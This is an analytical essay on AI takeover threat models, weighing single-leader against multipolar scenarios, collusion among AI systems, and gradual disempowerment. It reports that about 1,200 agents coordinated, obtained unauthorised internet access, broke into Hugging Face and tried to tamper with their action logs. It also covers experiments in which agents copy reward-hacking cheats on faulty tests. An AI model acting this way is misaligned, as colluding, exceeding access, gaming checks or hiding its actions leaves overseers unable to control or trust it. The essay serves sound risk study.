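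Small Spanish forces conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, which some participants in the discussion see as proof that a small group with better technology can defeat millions of people. Others object that the Spaniards had many local allies and that European diseases weakened their opponents. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could find human allies too, for example by advising one side in a war. That is a reasonable reply about allies, but the AI would then depend on people who could withdraw their support.

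A lead gives no power over rivals if its holder is unwilling to use it. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and didn't use them to take over the world. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons of its own. Such an attack might have failed. A participant in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion points out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

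Rivals may act before they know what the leader will do. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might consider attacking American data centres if it expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months before China did. Leopold Aschenbrenner asserts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. The more governments believe this, whether or not it is true, the stronger their reason to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence.

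Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for a short lead to become decisive, because they need no new factories and can spread in days. Chan and colleagues use cyberspace as their example of a field where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But the owner of a better model can still be attacked with weaker ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had used Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet distributed to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. To dominate its rivals, the leader would have to break into their systems and disable their ability to strike back before they caught up.

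## Whether the risk argument needs a single first system

If the leading developers stay within months of one another, there could be several AI systems of similar ability instead of one dominant system. The blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems from a "fully diluted" world with an almost unlimited number. Some people expect either to be safer than a single winner because rival systems would keep each other in check, though that would not necessarily protect people.

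### The argument in four premises

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences that threaten human survival. Arguments of this kind usually have four premises:

1. People build AI systems that are much more capable than humans.
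2. Some of these systems have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. These systems can gain power, and doing so helps them reach their goals.
4. Nothing stops them before the loss of control becomes permanent.

Assumptions about takeoff speed, spare hardware and the number of systems can all support the premises, though they aren't part of any premise. In a fast takeoff, developers have less time to find and correct bad goals, and governments have less time to react. A hardware overhang makes it easier for AI to gain power, because a large number of copies can start working at once. The single-first-system assumption mainly supports the last premise, since no comparable AI would exist to intervene.

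Christiano says in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that removing almost any one of the factors he mentions would still leave some risk. But a single factor can greatly affect how large the risk is. Suppose the four premises have chances of 90%, 50%, 80% and 80%, each assuming the ones before it. Together they give a 29% chance of catastrophe. If competition between several systems cuts the last figure to 30%, the total falls to 11%. The argument would still hold without a single leader, but most of the original risk in this example depends on assuming one.

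### Removing one assumption at a time

If takeoff lasts ten years, people have time to notice failures in weaker systems and fix them. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano calls fast takeoff a key risk factor but still worries about a takeoff that lasts several years, partly because people may not get a useful warning. If they promptly fix every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to take expensive precautions.

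Yudkowsky and Soares add that a gradual change can still be too fast. Intelligence rose from chimpanzee level to human level without a sudden break, yet other animals could not adapt. The comparison is imperfect because chimpanzees could not study or regulate early humans.

Without a hardware overhang, the first powerful systems would be few and expensive to run. This would slow any attempt to gain power, but only until better software or more chips allowed more copies. An overhang can also make up for limited ability by allowing many copies to run at once. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with human-like research and planning skills could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it. If large numbers can substitute for superintelligence, the risk argument does not need its first premise. With few copies, the argument depends much more on how capable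 each one is.

The single-first-system assumption is harder to replace. In his earlier report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith states the argument without it by considering the power that misaligned systems gain together. If ten systems each took over a tenth of the world's factories, power grids and weapons, people would have lost control as completely as if one system had taken everything. But anyone making this version of the argument has to explain why well-behaved systems would fail to stop the misaligned ones, or why there would be no well-behaved systems.

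### The case for several systems

If a single system dominates, the outcome depends on whether its goals are good. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that people have never agreed on what good goals would be, so even a developer who could choose them exactly might choose badly. With several systems, one mistake need not decide the future. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the book *Gaming the Future* expresses hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

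*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay published in *Science*, predicts that the next intelligence explosion will come from billions of people and AI agents working together, not from one mind that improves itself. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from language, writing and institutions, which let people combine what they knew. The essay warns that policies designed to prevent a single all-powerful AI may target something that will never exist. It also suggests how institutions could use AI to check one another. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards.

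Human history is good evidence that groups can achieve far more than individuals. It is weaker evidence about the form AI will take, because humans could not enlarge or copy their brains and so could advance only by cooperating. An intelligence explosion involving many agents would not automatically be safe either.

Defenders might also have tools as good as the attackers'. If every large company has a strong AI, each can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software. Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace with attack in largely digital fields such as software security. They contrast these with biology, where a virus spreads by itself but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Having equally good AI therefore protects defenders less where defence requires much more physical work than attack.

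### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether superintelligence would be an agent. He proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each perform a limited task, such as translating text or designing a circuit, and together can do anything a general intelligence could. Some of these systems develop new services, so AI could improve AI very quickly without any system rewriting itself or pursuing long-term goals of its own.

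Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system benefits from knowing chemistry, history and mathematics, but it uses that knowledge only to translate. If most advanced AI works like this, there is much less reason to expect AI systems to have conflicting goals. Drexler still sees risks from AI services. People could use them to build dangerous agents, and he thinks a company run by AI for unlimited profit could cause enormous harm.

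He also argues that people can use AI systems to check each other without the systems colluding. Several systems with different knowledge compete to propose solutions, and others compete to find flaws in the proposals. The critics keep no memory of earlier rounds, so they cannot return favours. This design is sensible, but it works better against bargains than against shared goals, because a critic that has the same goal as the system it is checking can approve a bad proposal without getting a favour in return.

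Language models fit only part of Drexler's picture. Companies sell translation, programming and medical advice as services, but a single general model can provide all of them. The forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's report for neglecting such models. In his own update, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler concedes that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought and that people will probably build them. He also notes that a model able to imitate many human characters could easily act out a dangerous one.

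Drexler still considers a powerful single agent riskier than an equally capable arrangement of specialised ones, and he stresses that long-term memory and communication between models are optional. He may be right about both, but developers now often give agents shared records and let them build on each other's work because this makes the agents more useful. The services model is therefore better as a proposal for safer AI than as a forecast of what companies will build.

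### A balance of power that leaves people out

Bayesian Investor reports Yudkowsky's concern that several powerful AIs would cooperate closely enough to act as one. They might inspect each other's code, or jointly build a new system they all trust. They could then make reliable agreements that people could neither verify nor join.

Suppose two AI systems each control 45% of the world's military power and people control the remaining 10%. Either AI would benefit from human support in a war against the other, so people would have some bargaining power. But the AIs could agree to divide the human share, which would leave each with 50% and avoid a war between them. In the 1880s, European governments similarly agreed on rules for claiming African territory without consulting the people who lived there.

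The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes such a bargain in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one of his stories, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. The agreement keeps the peace between them but does nothing for humans, who eventually run out of the resources they need to live.

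The bargaining argument is weaker early in a takeoff, when people still own the chips and run the power stations. An AI might then gain more by exposing a rival's plot than by joining it. The argument also depends on none of the powerful AIs caring about people. If one does, it could make human survival a condition of any agreement, and the others might accept because keeping people alive would take few of their resources. So human survival may not require every system to have good goals, as long as one with good goals is strong enough to bargain on people's behalf.

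A world with several systems may not stay that way. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, a reader suggests that AIs could avoid the costs of coordination by merging their goals, and that countries that allowed this would outcompete others until a single AI ran a whole economy. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also considers whether one power could emerge after a period with many. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity might survive with a handful of obedient superintelligences under different governments, but not indefinitely.

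### Whether a million copies are one system

Counting AI systems is harder than counting companies or chips. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counted all these copies as "basically 10 minds" that would decide almost everything.

Counting all copies of a model as a single system is right if they pursue the same goal, but they may not. If the goal is to build as many factories as possible, every copy can work towards it. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, two copies may compete for the same chips. Copies also take instructions from different people, so one working for a buyer may bargain hard against one working for the seller.

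Communication lets copies carry out a joint plan. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests that they were meant to complete separately. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They behaved more like one organisation than 1,200 separate systems, so a developer's intention to isolate agents is not enough to make them independent.

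Copies can fail together even without communicating, because they have the same flaws. The table shows five systems that each have a 10% chance of failing dangerously.

| Relationship between the five systems | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 41% | 0.001% |
| A shared flaw, which makes all five fail together, accounts for half of each system's risk | 28% | 5% |
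| Identical copies that always fail together | 10% | 10% |

The value of having several systems depends on how well the good ones can defend against a bad one. If four good systems can contain a bad one, the main danger is that all five fail, so it is safer for them to be as different as possible. But if a single bad system could do irreversible harm, for example by releasing an engineered virus, five different systems are more dangerous than five copies.

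Models from different companies are less alike than copies of one model, but developers use overlapping data and similar training methods, and some train their models on a competitor's answers. Five companies may therefore provide far fewer than five independent checks. Similarly, Dung and Mai argue that how well several safety techniques work as backups for one another depends on how strongly their failures are correlated.

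Different perspectives within one model are no substitute for independent systems. Evans and colleagues report that some reasoning models improve their answers by simulating a debate between different perspectives, which they call a "society of thought". Such debate can catch mistakes in reasoning, but the perspectives all come from the same training, so a goal or blind spot they share could persist however long the debate runs.

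### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agents act independently. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting agents again in each round of the longer experiments. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that followed these rules either submitted a correct program, which failed the faulty test, or reported that the test was wrong. Agents that cheated wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

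In team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, labeled as accepted or rejected by the system. The rates below come from different experiments with the same OpenAI model, so the comparison is rough.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI | 34% |
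| A teammate's cheat, accepted by the automatic check | 94% |

The third row matters most for mutual checks. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that later saw a cheat also cheated, even though nearly all of those cheats were labelled "rejected". Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading while other agents could still see how they worked.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. Each network included one agent set up to cheat and 64 set up to be honest. Among the rest, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

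Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. So honest agents can help, but they may need to give their warnings before an official check approves the bad behaviour.

These results are limited evidence about catastrophic risk. Breaking a rule to pass a faulty test is very different from seeking power, and the copied code also showed agents how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. About 80% of the agents used one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also did not always spread. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where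 it could see an accepted cheat.

The experiments show that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. They also support the case for using different models, since one model resisted a cheat that others copied. But it may be hard to know in advance which model will resist. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

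### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control without any AI agreeing to work against them. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that AI will be better at achieving what people can measure than what they really want. An automated police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and a company might raise profits by manipulating its customers. People could correct such problems for a while, but eventually the corrections would require AI they did not fully understand. There might never be a moment when most people agreed that something had gone badly wrong.

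Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence, since performing well in training is a good way to gain it. Such systems would be useful and well behaved as long as people could replace them. Then a war or serious cyberattack might cause some automated systems to fail, and those failures might disrupt others. Once people could no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems would have no reason to keep cooperating. They would not need a leader or a plan, because the same change in circumstances would affect all of them at once.

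Conflict between automated systems could have a similar effect. The blogger xuenay (2016) cites Bostrom's observation that even simple programs can interact in unexpected ways, as in the 2010 Flash Crash, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. In one of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. This scenario requires systems that react faster than people can intervene, but not a rapid rise in AI ability.

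In Critch's main story, ordinary competition leads companies to adopt AI managers, because firms that keep human ones fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and governments that impose strict rules on them lose business to more lenient ones. People get cheap goods for years, but the companies gradually stop depending on people and eventually use up resources that humans need. Critch argues that correcting or shutting down one system would not help, because competition would lead another to take its place.

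The story does not fully explain why AI managers that served their shareholders would let those shareholders die. Providing for people may not cost enough to make a company uncompetitive. If a company that reinvests everything grows by 10% a year, one that sets aside 1% of its investment for human needs grows by 9.9%, and after 50 years it is only about 4% smaller. Keeping people in charge could slow growth far more. If human approval reduces a company's growth from 10% to 5% a year, after 20 years it is about 40% as large as its rival. Competition is a stronger reason to expect people to lose control than to expect them to lose their food supply, although losing control would make them less able to protect it.

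*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work, most people lose both their wages and the influence that comes with being needed. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

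Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit lobbying against rules that protect human jobs. People might remain rich in absolute terms, through investments or government payments, while their share of power shrinks. In a worse case, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford basic needs. Neither outcome requires a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that deliberately seeks power.

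This makes gradual disempowerment a separate argument from the one with four premises, with its own weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that both assume AI will progress without interruption and governments will not use the time available to protect people's income and political rights. Oil-rich states are a partial test of the argument, because many depend little on taxing their citizens. Some are undemocratic, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, remains one. Established institutions can therefore survive a change in where the government's money comes from, though Norway still needs its people to run the country.

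### Which risks need which assumptions

The argument for catastrophic risk does not need a single first system. If there are several comparable systems, the argument needs another reason why they would fail to protect people, such as a shared flaw or an agreement among the systems that excludes people. Nobody has measured how likely these are. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, which separates it from a deliberate takeover by one system. The table applies a similar test to the main risks.

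| Risk | Needs a single leader? | Needs speed? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system or project defeats every rival | Yes | Usually, to turn a small lead into a large one | Rivals cannot catch up or retaliate in time |
| New weapons arrive before defences against them | No | Yes | Defence takes longer to build than attack |
| Automated forces start a war by mistake | No | Yes, in how quickly systems react | Governments let AI control or trigger retaliation |
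| AI systems make an agreement that excludes people | No | No | No powerful AI cares enough about people to bargain for them |
| Copies or similar models fail together | No | No | Shared flaws, and too few independent systems to contain the damage |
| Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating in a crisis | No | No, but speed leaves less time to detect them | People depend on systems they cannot replace |
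| People gradually lose economic and political power | No | No, but speed leaves less time to adapt | AI replaces most human work, and institutions fail to protect people |
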